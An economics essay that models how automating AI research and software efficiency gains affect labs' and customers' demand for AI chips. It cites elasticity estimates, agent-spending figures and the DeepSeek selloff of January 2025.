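Suppose a year of a researcher's work is worth $500,000 to a lab. A rented chip costs money for all 8,760 hours of the year. If the chip supplies the work of *n* researchers, the most the lab should pay for it is

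break-even rent = $500,000 × *n* / 8,760 per hour.

A chip that supplies a tenth of a researcher justifies about $5.70 an hour, and one that supplies a whole researcher justifies about $57.

AI companies seem to pay much less than that now. Anthropic's compute bill for the second quarter of 2026 was $5.6 billion, or about $2.15 an hour for each of the 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates it was using in December 2025. The same calculation for OpenAI, using its $50 billion of compute commitments for 2026, gives about $3.30. Both figures are probably too high, because the companies have added chips since December. At $2 an hour, a chip would cover its cost by doing 3.5% of a researcher's work.

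Better models raise *n*. Cunningham and colleagues treat AI research labor as inference compute multiplied by a measure of model quality. They cite estimates of the tradeoff between the two, which imply that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is equivalent to 16% to 35% more inference compute. Going from a tenth of a researcher per chip to one would then take about 8 to 15 points, which is less than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. However, the estimates are out of date and combine two studies of different tasks.

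The current value of *n* is harder to estimate. One chip can serve several agents at once, but a large model needs many chips. Cunningham and colleagues also found no public data on how much labs spend on inference for research.

### Why the next researcher is worth less

The $500,000 is the value of one more researcher at a lab where researchers are scarce. Automation would end the scarcity, so each further researcher would add less. The production function behind the compute bottleneck shows how much less. As before, set experimental compute *K* and research labor *L* to one at the start, with equal weights. When labor grows and the pace of progress rises to *Y*, the value of one more researcher changes by a factor of

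(*Y*/*L*)^(1/σ),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. The table applies this factor to a chip that runs one whole researcher and is worth $57 an hour at the start. It assumes that each unit of progress is worth the same to the lab. The last row uses the higher of Whitfill and Wu's two main estimates of σ.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Break-even rent with 10 times the labor | Break-even rent with 900 times the labor |
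|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.90 | under 1 cent |
| 0.8 | $11 | 16 cents |
| 1 | $18 | $1.90 |
| 2.58 | $42 | $37 |

With an elasticity of one, a lab would keep renting chips to run more researchers until it had about 900 times its original labor, at which point the break-even rent would have fallen to roughly the current rent. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would stop at ten times its original labor. The $57 figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of what the first few chips are worth, but it is little help in predicting how many the lab would want.

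Tasks that only people can do lower the value further. In Tadepalli's model, AI research consists of many tasks that complement one another. If AI can do a share *α* of them, even unlimited AI labor can't raise research capacity above

(1 − *α*)^(−1/(1 − *s*))

times what the human researchers could do alone, where *s* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli uses 0.61 for *s*. If AI can do half the tasks, the ceiling is about 5.9. A lab with 100 AI researchers for every human would already be at 5.5, and a chip running one more of them would be worth about 16 cents an hour. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the same workforce would reach 68 times the human output, and the extra chip would be worth about $26 an hour.

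Both cases have the same number of chips and of researchers per chip, so the difference comes entirely from the range of tasks the model can do. Jones (2025) argues that, across research fields, the effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are, and that these factors also affect the return on research spending. A lab's demand for chips could therefore stay modest for some time and then rise suddenly when a new model takes over tasks that had been holding up the rest.

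### Experiments become the scarce input

Even when chips are no longer worth much for running AI researchers, they may still be worth a lot for running experiments. If labor and experimental compute are complements, abundant labor makes the compute more valuable, just as having more cooks makes a stove more valuable. In the production function, the value of one more unit of experimental compute changes by a factor of *Y*^(1/σ).

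At an elasticity of 0.5, this factor approaches four as labor becomes unlimited. The speed of research at most doubles, and compute's share of the value of research rises from half to all of it. Each chip becomes four times as valuable because both the output and compute's share of it double.

The next table compares four elasticities, each with 900 times the labor. The third column still assumes that each unit of progress is worth the same. The last column assumes that each doubling of the pace is worth the same, so going from 10 to 20 times the original speed is worth only as much as going from one to two.

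| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Gain in pace from doubling experimental compute | Value of one more experimental chip (start = 1), equal value per unit of progress | Value of one more experimental chip (start = 1), equal value per doubling of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 78% | 14 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 41% | 30 | 1.0 |
| 2.58 | 1% | 9 | 0.03 |

A lab limited by compute therefore needs chips most, because it has hardly any other way to speed up. A lab with an elasticity of 2.58 gains only about 1% by doubling its experimental compute and can carry on without new chips.

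The lab that needs chips most may not be the one that would pay the most for them. If every unit of progress is worth the same, the value of an experimental chip rises most at an elasticity around one, because a tighter bottleneck also limits how much research there is to improve. If each doubling of the pace is worth the same, the lab with the tightest bottleneck would pay the most. The second assumption seems more realistic for a lab already moving 30 times as fast as before, but a close race with a rival could make even small gains in speed very valuable.

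OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), says that compute already limits the company's research and may do so more as other bottlenecks diminish. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. OpenAI links this to greater use of agents but notes that its compute had also grown a great deal, so the record doesn't show which input was scarcer. When new security restrictions interrupted some of its training that month, researchers soon found other uses for most of the chips, which is a small sign that compute was scarce.

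### What OpenAI's researchers spend on agents

OpenAI has also published figures on how much AI labor its researchers use. At the start of 2026 the median researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI's November follow-up, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, gives a median of $2,400 a day for October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

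The median therefore quadrupled in about two months, which fits the monthly doubling estimated by Emberson in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. At list prices, the median researcher's agents now cost more per working day than a researcher who costs $500,000 a year, or about $2,000 per working day. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) quotes an Nvidia vice president whose team's compute costs far more than its employees.

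These figures show that a lab is willing to let researchers use a great deal of inference, but not what the lab pays for it. OpenAI runs its own models on chips it rents mostly under long contracts, and its cost could be well below the list price. The figures also exclude the compute for the experiments that the agents help run. "Researcher" covers everyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and the September figures leave out some of their agent use.

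Agent-hours are a poor proxy for both the value of research and chip-hours. The Rundown AI reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, up from 3.1 in August, but notes that running time is a poor guide to quality. By August, agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every human hour, according to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026), but an agent in an interactive session spent 80% of the time idle, waiting for a person to reply.

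OpenAI's agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Some of this increase may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, rather than from better models. In the six months before the September report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks. Fortune (2026) reports that a few people at OpenAI run many agents comfortably, while most are more hesitant. Some of the heaviest use may be for show, since Landymore describes engineers in the industry competing over the size of their bills.

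A survey in the November report comes closer to measuring value. The 101 respondents said what share of their team they would give up to have frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. On a team of ten, that implies six people with agents would do as much as ten without them, so the agents add about two thirds of a researcher for each person who stays. If a researcher's salary is $500,000 a year, that is worth about $1,300 per working day, well short of the $2,400 list price. This comparison is crude because it relies on a hypothetical question and an assumed salary, but it suggests either that OpenAI's own costs are much lower than its list prices or that some of the use isn't worth what a customer would pay for it.

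For every thousand researchers, $2,400 per working day comes to $600 million a year, a little over 1% of OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget. The average is probably higher than the median, given how much the top users spend. But if use kept doubling every month, even $600 million would reach $50 billion in less than seven months. Well before then, OpenAI would have to ration its agents, run them more cheaply, take chips from other work or buy more compute, and only buying more compute would add to anyone's capital spending.

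### How capability pays for compute

A high break-even rent gives a lab a reason to buy chips, but the lab also needs the money. That money could come from an economic feedback loop, in which more capable AI earns revenue or attracts investment, the lab spends that money on compute, and the compute makes its AI more capable.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this loop with the technological one for the economy as a whole. In the model, AI labor is the product of software quality, the number of chips and the quality of each chip. More AI labor raises output, and the economy reinvests part of that output in chips, which supply more AI labor.

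An earlier presentation, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, reduces the condition for explosive growth to a single line. Let *f* be the share of tasks that AI performs in software research (*f*_S), hardware research (*f*_H), other research (*f*_A) and the production of goods and services (*f*_Y). Growth explodes if

*f*_S + 5*f*_H + 0.5*f*_A + *f*_Y > 1.

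Hardware research has the largest coefficient because, in the historical record, chips have improved much more per unit of research effort than other technologies.

Fully automating software research brings the sum exactly to the threshold. If AI also does 5% of the tasks in each of the other three areas, those areas add 0.25, 0.025 and 0.05, for a total of about 1.3. Most of the increase comes from better chip designs, which add compute only when someone buys the new chips. In the 2026 simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, in which growth becomes infinite in finite time.

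Six years is much longer than the months a software loop might need. Cunningham and colleagues leave the larger economic loops out of their main calibration partly because they expect those loops to be slower. Forethought puts the chance that chip production could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 80%, against about 50% for software. So the chip production loop is probably the more reliable one, and it would be the easiest to see in spending data, but it may start to matter only after a software takeoff is well under way.

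The economic loop can run faster inside one company, because a growing AI developer can buy more chips without waiting for the whole economy to grow. Cunningham and colleagues think this is already happening. Coding agents are the clearest case. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes them as both an enormous source of revenue and the tool that is speeding up AI research. So the same improvement in a model can raise both the number of chips a lab wants and the number it can afford.

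Investors can speed the loop up further. Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year, but Cunningham and colleagues note that investors, betting on future revenue, still supply most of the labs' budgets. Anthropic's listing in November raised enough to cover more than three years of compute at its second-quarter rate of spending. With that much money, a lab could buy chips for automated researchers long before those researchers earned anything. The purchases would look the same if they were based on a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

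### When better research brings in little money

The loop breaks if AI gets better at AI research without getting much better at work that customers pay for. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which add to economic output. The software loop requires only narrow capabilities, so an AI that was superb at making training runs more efficient could start a self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic progress while remaining mediocre at law, medicine or office work.

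In their equations, every economic channel contains the same factor, the percentage by which output, or a single lab's budget, grows when capability rises by 1%. If that factor is zero, the economic channels disappear and the software loop has to sustain itself. Broad skills might stop responding to better algorithms if, for example, they depend on data that labs don't have. Even if broad skills improve, companies have to use them. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language account of their model, Davidson and colleagues make the boost to the wider economy conditional on AI being used throughout it.

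There is already some evidence that AI progress is uneven, so narrow skills could improve faster than broader research ability. In a November 2026 assessment described by The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals, and OpenAI's researchers still complain about their agents' judgment.

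A completely narrow acceleration seems unlikely, however. AI systems improve most readily at tasks whose results are easy to check, including algorithm tuning and much of programming and mathematics. Programming has a large market. Cunningham and colleagues expect such an acceleration to affect the real economy, but very unevenly. A lab's coding revenue might soar while the rest of its business grew at the old rate. The added revenue would pay for more chips, but fewer than a broad advance would.

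A narrow acceleration might also be short. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts in which AI improves one part of the training process until another part limits further progress. If the low-level programs that run on a chip use half of its theoretical capacity, perfecting them can only double their efficiency. A lab in such a spurt could have excellent uses for more chips but little new revenue to buy them with. It would have to persuade investors with internal results, because its customers would have noticed little change.

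## Do efficiency gains raise or lower total spending on compute?

A lab's own research is only one source of demand for chips, and customers account for much of the rest. Better software reduces the compute each task takes, but it also makes tasks cheaper, so customers buy more of them.

### The condition

Suppose better software lets each chip do *A* times as much AI work, while the rent of a chip stays the same and competition forces sellers to pass on the whole saving. The price of AI work then falls to 1/*A* of its old level. Let ε be the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If ε is the same at every price, customers buy *A*^ε times as much work. Each chip does *A* times as much of it, so spending on chips changes by a factor of

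*A*^ε / *A* = *A*^(ε − 1).

After a tenfold gain in efficiency, spending halves at an elasticity of 0.7, stays the same at 1 and roughly triples at 1.5.

| Price elasticity (ε) | Spending after a 10-fold gain (start = 1) | Spending after a 1,000-fold gain (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 1.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | 3.2 | 32 |

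If the elasticity is close to one, spending hardly registers even an enormous improvement in software. At 1.1, a thousandfold gain only doubles it.

The result also depends on how much of the saving sellers pass on to customers. Suppose each chip does ten times as much work, but the seller only halves the price of that work. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 2.8 times as much work, and the seller needs 72% fewer chips. If a price war makes prices fall faster than costs, sellers can need more chips than the formula predicts.

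The formula also leaves out improvements in the models themselves. A model that can finish a day's programming attracts customers who wouldn't have used a chatbot for that work at any price. Let *B* be the factor by which better models raise the amount of work that customers want at a given price. Spending then changes by

*B* × *A*^(ε − 1).

At an elasticity of 0.7, a tenfold efficiency gain raises spending if *B*, the factor by which demand at a given price grows, is more than about 2. Faster efficiency gains require faster demand growth to keep spending level. If efficiency triples in a year, demand at a given price has to grow by 39% that year, compared with eightfold if efficiency rises a thousandfold.

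### The Jevons paradox and Epoch AI's argument

People who expect efficiency to raise spending often cite the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption rose sharply after James Watt's steam engine reduced the coal needed for a given task. In June 2026, Fortune reported that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, saw the same pattern in AI. The price of a token, the unit of text that models process and sellers bill for, had fallen by more than 90% since 2023, yet spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Those figures cover different periods, and spending may have risen because models improved rather than because tokens became cheaper.

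In the formula, the Jevons paradox requires a price elasticity of demand above one. Compute corresponds to coal, while tokens are closer to the work that steam engines did. Token use rises after a price cut at any elasticity above zero, so a surge in tokens doesn't establish the paradox unless the compute used to produce them also rises.

Epoch AI argued in a 2025 essay that algorithmic progress tends to raise spending on compute, but considered the analogy with energy weak. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency lowers total energy use, because the extra demand is too small to cancel the saving. The effect also varies between markets, so coal use in 1865 is poor evidence about chips today. More efficient use of water has often increased total consumption, whereas better fuel economy in cars mostly saves drivers money.

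Epoch AI's essay instead uses the elasticity of substitution between AI and the other things the economy buys, including human labor. This differs from the elasticity between labor and compute inside a research lab. If the economy-wide elasticity is above one, AI's share of GDP rises as AI gets cheaper. As long as AI is a small part of the economy, this condition is nearly the same as a price elasticity of demand for AI above one.

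The essay gives two reasons to expect spending to rise. The first is a "performance effect". Larger training runs produce better models, and a better algorithm usually increases the performance a developer can expect from a run of any given size, so a very large run becomes a better investment. The second is a "substitution effect". As AI services become cheaper and better, businesses use them in place of other inputs. If AI replaces labor easily enough, total spending on AI rises even though each unit costs less.

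The historical record fits this argument. Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold during the deep learning era, even though algorithms were becoming much more efficient, so efficiency gains don't necessarily reduce spending. But we can't infer the elasticity from this record, because models were also improving and investors were becoming more enthusiastic. Spending can rise steeply even at an elasticity of 0.7 if *B* grows fast enough.

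Epoch AI uses labor's share of the economy to suggest how far spending on compute could rise. If AI could do all human work, businesses would have reason to spend about as much on compute as they now spend on workers. Labor receives about 60% of US GDP, and computing hardware accounted for about 0.6% when Epoch's essay appeared, so hardware's share could rise a hundredfold. The gap has since narrowed. In *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, Roytburg (2026) puts the flow of capital into AI at roughly 2% of GDP a year, although that figure covers different items from the 0.6%.

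Labor's share is more useful as an upper limit on what businesses would pay for today's work than as a forecast of what they will pay. No business would pay a human wage for AI work if a competing seller offered it for much less. If efficiency and competition pushed the price to a hundredth of the wage, businesses would have to find uses for a hundred times as much work to spend as much as they once did on wages.

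### Why spending could level off

Conventional computing is the best precedent for a slowdown in spending. The inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006, according to figures from the economist William Nordhaus that Epoch AI cites. Spending on computers still rose from a negligible share of US GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000. Investment in computing fell after the dot-com crash and has grown only modestly since, and its share of GDP has shrunk, even though computation kept getting cheaper.

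Someone estimating the elasticity from data available in 2000 would have put it above one and expected computing's share to keep rising. Epoch AI suggests the market became saturated. A first mobile phone is very useful, but a second adds little, however cheap it is. The same could happen with AI once nearly everyone has a good model for routine tasks. Halving the compute needed for a reply would then roughly halve the compute used, because few people would want twice as many replies.

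Demand for AI has so far been narrow, which fits this concern. Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, attributes the shortage of AI capacity in the first half of 2026 to essentially one use, software development, which is a fairly small field. If programmers had all the AI help they could use, spending would depend on finding another large market. Evans also notes that a consumer product with hundreds of millions of daily users could need more computing capacity than exists at any price. The next big use could therefore raise spending very quickly, but no one knows what it will be or when it will arrive.

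Epoch AI replies that AI, unlike phones, could replace labor across much of the economy. Epoch AI accepts that spending on compute would probably fall if AI stalled at the level of the chatbots of early 2025. AI has since improved well beyond that level, so if demand saturated today, the cause would more likely be slow adoption, or cheap models that are good enough for most work.

Slow adoption matters especially in a takeoff because software can improve within weeks, while a business needs longer to find suitable tasks, check the results and reorganize its work. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, the accelerating phase lasts about one financial quarter, which gives customers very little time to find uses for far more AI work. Spending on compute to serve them could fall during that quarter even if it would rise enormously over ten years.

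### Cheaper small models and better large ones

The effect on spending also depends on which models become more efficient. A company might spend $80 million on compute for its largest models and $20 million on compute for small ones. If only the small models become ten times more efficient, total spending falls to $90 million at an elasticity of 0.7 and rises to about $143 million at 1.5. But the small models may become good enough to take over some of the large models' work. If they take over a quarter of it at a twentieth of the cost, spending on that work falls from $20 million to $1 million.

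A technique that improves even the largest models makes bigger training runs worthwhile and can attract customers with harder tasks. Epoch AI expects the architectural improvements in V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to help even at unprecedented scale. It contrasts them with distillation, or training one model to imitate another, which mostly gives more people access to existing abilities. Algorithms whose advantage grows with scale, such as those Gundlach and colleagues identified, give developers the most reason to buy more chips.

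Buyers have responded to cheaper AI by choosing better models and by settling for cheaper ones. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to hundreds of models. The lowest price for a model about as capable as GPT-4 had fallen roughly a thousandfold in two years. Yet the average price customers paid per token stayed fairly steady during 2025 because they kept moving to more capable models.

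Launches of individual models had different effects. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its use grew almost exactly as much as use of the previous Sonnet shrank. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was cheap and fast but not among the most capable models, seemed to add new demand without taking much from other models. This doesn't establish that cheap models raise compute spending more, because tokens are a poor measure of compute. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), prices for tokens of different quality span two orders of magnitude, and a large model generally needs far more compute per token than a small one. A modest shift toward large models can therefore affect compute spending more than a large increase in cheap tokens.

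In 2026 many buyers began switching to cheaper models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* uses spending data from American businesses on Ramp's corporate payments platform. It reports that the average price these businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September. The most advanced models' share of tokens dropped from a peak of 53% in August to 45%. Some companies had made cheaper models the default for their employees. Few businesses on the platform used open-source or Chinese models, so most of the shift was toward OpenAI's and Anthropic's cheaper models.

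### Efficiency gains at OpenAI

OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how Sol, the flagship version of GPT-5.6, helped make the company's own service more efficient. Sol rewrote the low-level programs that run on the chips, and this and related work cut the cost of serving models by 20%. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on a smaller model that drafts several tokens for the main model to check at once, which raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%.

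This is a small, real example of AI improving AI software on existing chips, and it didn't leave OpenAI with spare chips. The company wrote that "model demand is growing faster than capacity". A 20% cut in cost lets the same chips serve 25% more work, but at the recent growth rate, the world's capacity to run agents grows by that much in less than eight weeks. A seller with customers already waiting can use the freed capacity immediately, and its orders for new chips depend on how much unmet demand it expects to remain.

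Other companies described similar shortages in mid-2026. Tunguz's *There's not enough AI* quotes Alphabet's chief executive calling the company "supply constrained" and Amazon's chief executive predicting a capacity shortage through 2027. All three companies had an interest in reassuring investors that their spending was justified.

OpenAI's prices make the shortage harder to interpret. The day after describing the efficiency gains, OpenAI cut Terra's price by 20% and Luna's by 80%, and it credited Sol's work with making the cuts possible (Willison, 2026). Together, the two gains with published figures would lower the cost of a token by only about 30%. OpenAI also reports large savings from spreading work more evenly across its chips, but gives no figure for them. Competition is another likely reason for the cuts. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes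 falling token prices partly to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that can't meet demand would normally have little reason to cut a price by 80%. The cut makes more sense if Luna uses few chips and the shortage is mainly in capacity for larger models.

### Estimates of the price elasticity

Measuring the elasticity is difficult because better models usually cost more and attract more use. Demirer and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing companies that host the same open-source model on OpenRouter at different prices. Their data contain 32,539 observations, each covering one host of one model on one day. The estimated elasticity is 0.55 without controls for differences between models, 1.08 when they compare prices for the same model, and 1.11 when they also control for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity. The standard error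 of the last estimate implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5.

The elasticity for the whole market is probably lower in the short run. When a customer switches to a cheaper host, the switch counts as new demand for that host, although total use stays the same. OpenRouter also automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts, which makes customers look more sensitive to price than they are. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that their results are evidence against a short-run Jevons paradox. They say the response could be larger over several years, since businesses take time to decide how to use AI.

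*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also describes overall demand as inelastic. Businesses keep paying high prices when the result is worth much more than the tokens, such as when a few dollars of AI use saves a programmer an hour. But the study finds some evidence of the Jevons paradox among very cheap, fast models, which people began using for many more tasks.

Discounts on GPT-5.6 were closer to an experiment. From July 27 to August 14, 2026, OpenAI sold Terra and Luna at half price through OpenRouter. OpenAI's own price cuts began during that period and brought total discounts to 60% for Terra and 90% for Luna. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. Use of Sol, which had no discount, rose by only 11%. Assuming Terra and Luna would otherwise have grown at the same rate as Sol,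 the implied elasticities are about 1.8 and 1.1. Customers can't store tokens, so hoarding doesn't explain the increase.

These elasticities are for two products, however, and about three quarters of the market share that Terra and Luna gained came from other companies' models. Something besides price was also raising demand. Average daily use was 38% higher in the six days after the half-price offer ended than during the offer. Only about a third of the customers who had tried the discounted models were still using them, so the growth probably came from larger accounts. The discount may have led those accounts to adopt the models permanently, which a short-run elasticity doesn't capture.

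OpenRouter also publishes an elasticity for all paid use on its platform. This elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth (up to November 16), according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). Between early January and mid-November, weekly token use grew 44-fold and spending 7.6-fold, while the average price fell by 83%. In the latest four weeks, token use was 39% higher than in the preceding four, but spending was flat.

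Quarterly figures like these combine customers' response to price with the growth in demand that better models would have produced anyway. If the price halves while demand at any given price doubles, an elasticity calculated from the totals is too high by one. The decline in measured elasticity from 5.5 to 1.2 may therefore mean that customers became less sensitive to price, or only that demand was growing more slowly for other reasons. The data also exclude subscriptions and purchases made directly from AI companies. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, still considers the data useful because OpenRouter's users are mostly developers and others eager to use the newest models.

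Ramp's data from a wider range of businesses are similar. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz 2026) finds an 11.1-fold rise in token use but only a 4.7-fold rise in spending. As counterevidence, Tunguz cites Anthropic's prospectus, which shows a 13.6-fold rise in sales, although one company can grow by taking customers from others. Phillips reports that spending growth had slowed sharply by late November, most of all among the heaviest users of AI. In August, monthly spending per employee at the top 1% of firms on Ramp's platform had fallen by 9.7%, to $7,205. Ramp warns that this may partly reflect summer vacations and that later data could change the figure.

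Demand for chips can grow even when customers' spending is flat. In OpenRouter's latest four weeks, the average price per token fell by about 28%, so the same spending bought more tokens. If the compute needed per token had fallen as much, the number of chips in use would have stayed level. If each chip had instead become only 10% more productive, serving those tokens would have taken 26% more chips, and sellers would have accepted lower margins. The second case is plausible in 2026, since Phillips reports that AI chip rents rose while token prices fell. But sellers can't cover growing compute bills from flat revenue for long, so investors would have to make up the difference. Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, makes a similar point about Google, which processes 330 times as many tokens as two years earlier, while prices have fallen almost as fast. Cheaper AI alone therefore does little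 to fund new data centers.

The available estimates are too imprecise to predict whether efficiency gains would raise or lower total spending on compute. At one end of the interval from Demirer and colleagues, a thousandfold efficiency gain would cut spending to about an eighth, while at the other it would raise spending 32-fold. Short-run estimates are the most relevant to a takeoff that lasts months, and they suggest that lower prices alone would do little to raise customers' spending in that time. A surge in spending would have to come mainly from work that earlier models couldn't do, and customers would have to adopt the new models within those months.

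## What did the DeepSeek selloff of January 2025 show?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to match OpenAI's best at a small fraction of the cost. Investors had to decide quickly whether more efficient AI would raise or lower spending on chips. They sold chip stocks, and Nvidia's one-day loss of market value was the largest in US stock-market history. Within about a week, two of the biggest chip buyers announced that they would spend far more in 2025 than in 2024.

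### From the V3 report to the selloff

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI in its trading. In late December 2024, DeepSeek published the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a language model comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and puts its training cost at $5.576 million. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained further to reason through a problem before answering, and let anyone download it. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on benchmarks. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens of output for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

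Most of the market reaction came a week later. Fortune's *DeepSeek shakes up stocks as traders fear for U.S. tech leadership* (2025) reported that talk spread over the weekend of January 25 about a cheap model that ran on less advanced chips. DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US download chart. On Monday, January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing $589 billion of market value, according to The Edge Singapore. The previous record for a one-day loss, also Nvidia's, was about $279 billion.

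Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, attributes the market's delayed reaction to the time adoption data and outside analyses took to circulate. Mainstream attention also peaked a week after R1 came out, which is why *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of social media posts, dates the event to January 27 rather than to the release.

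Little of the technical information was new by then. The training cost had been public for a month, and Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek had developed most of the ingredients of R1 during 2024. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) points out that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1. Google's model beat R1 on the few benchmarks Google reported but got none of the attention. The date of the selloff therefore reflects when investors noticed DeepSeek more than when the software improved.

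### What the $6 million covered

The $5.576 million is what it would have cost to rent the chips for V3's final training run. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export controls. The run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or just under two months, and DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour. The V3 report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

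Many news reports treated the figure as the cost of developing R1. *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025), for example, repeated the claim that DeepSeek had developed its new model in two months for under $6 million, or 3% to 5% of the reported cost of o1. But the figure was for V3, and R1 required additional training. Epoch AI estimated that this training cost about $1 million. DeepSeek later put it at $294,000, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*.

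Epoch AI found it implausible that DeepSeek had understated its costs, as some analysts suspected. It calculated the arithmetic needed to train a model of V3's size on 14.8 trillion tokens and compared it with the most the reported chips could do in the reported time. The chips would have run at about 23% of their theoretical capacity, an unimpressive rate, so the reported cost is if anything high for such a model.

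The figure was accurate but covered only a small part of DeepSeek's spending. Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek and the hedge fund High-Flyer shared about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, and that the servers cost about $1.6 billion. On that estimate, V3's training run used about 4% of the chips. The chips also served customers, ran High-Flyer's trading models and supported research. One of DeepSeek's main innovations, a way to reduce the memory a model needs, took a team several months of work and experiments. Final training runs were also a small part of OpenAI's research compute.

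R1's low price was also a poor guide to its efficiency. Epoch AI thinks most of the roughly 30-fold price gap between R1 and o1 came from OpenAI's large markup and DeepSeek's willingness to sell at close to cost. Patel and colleagues also believe DeepSeek was making no money on R1. An investor who read the price gap as an efficiency gap would have greatly overestimated how many chips the new methods could save. A price war hurts companies that sell models, but it doesn't let them serve the same customers with fewer chips.

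### What investors seem to have believed

The losses on January 27 extended across the supply chain for data centers. Hansen and Alpert (2025), in *AI Stock Rout*, report that a large fund of semiconductor stocks fell 9.8% and a fund of uranium and nuclear companies fell 11.1%. Some power companies fell by a larger percentage than Nvidia. Vistra fell over 28%, Constellation Energy 20.8%, and GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, 21.5%. According to McKenna, even Texas Pacific Land, a landowner, had dropped more than 11% by mid-afternoon. Its shares had more than doubled in 2024 on hopes of a data-center boom in West Texas.

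Companies that might benefit from cheap AI did better. Apple rose 3.3% and Meta 1.9%. Amazon was almost unchanged, while Microsoft lost 2.1% and Alphabet 4.2%. The pattern fits a belief among investors that AI companies would need fewer chips and less electricity. If investors had feared only that a Chinese rival would take customers from American AI developers, they would have had little reason to sell power producers and more reason to sell Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI.

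Part of the pattern may simply reflect investors selling the previous year's winners. Vistra and Constellation were among the ten best performers in the S&P 500 in 2024, and when investors become nervous, they often start by selling popular stocks in which they have large gains. Utilities with weaker ties to AI, such as Duke Energy and Southern, rose that day, which is consistent with both this explanation and investors revising their forecasts of data-center demand.

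Zhao (2025) looked for the winners more systematically in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, a preliminary study of 3,474 US companies. Someone had mentioned generative AI on an earnings call in 2023 or 2024 at 733 of them, and Zhao treated these as the likely users and the rest as the comparison group. Zhao left AI developers and hardware makers out of this comparison. Zhao then measured each company's abnormal return from January 21 to January 28, which is the part of its return that general market movements don't explain.

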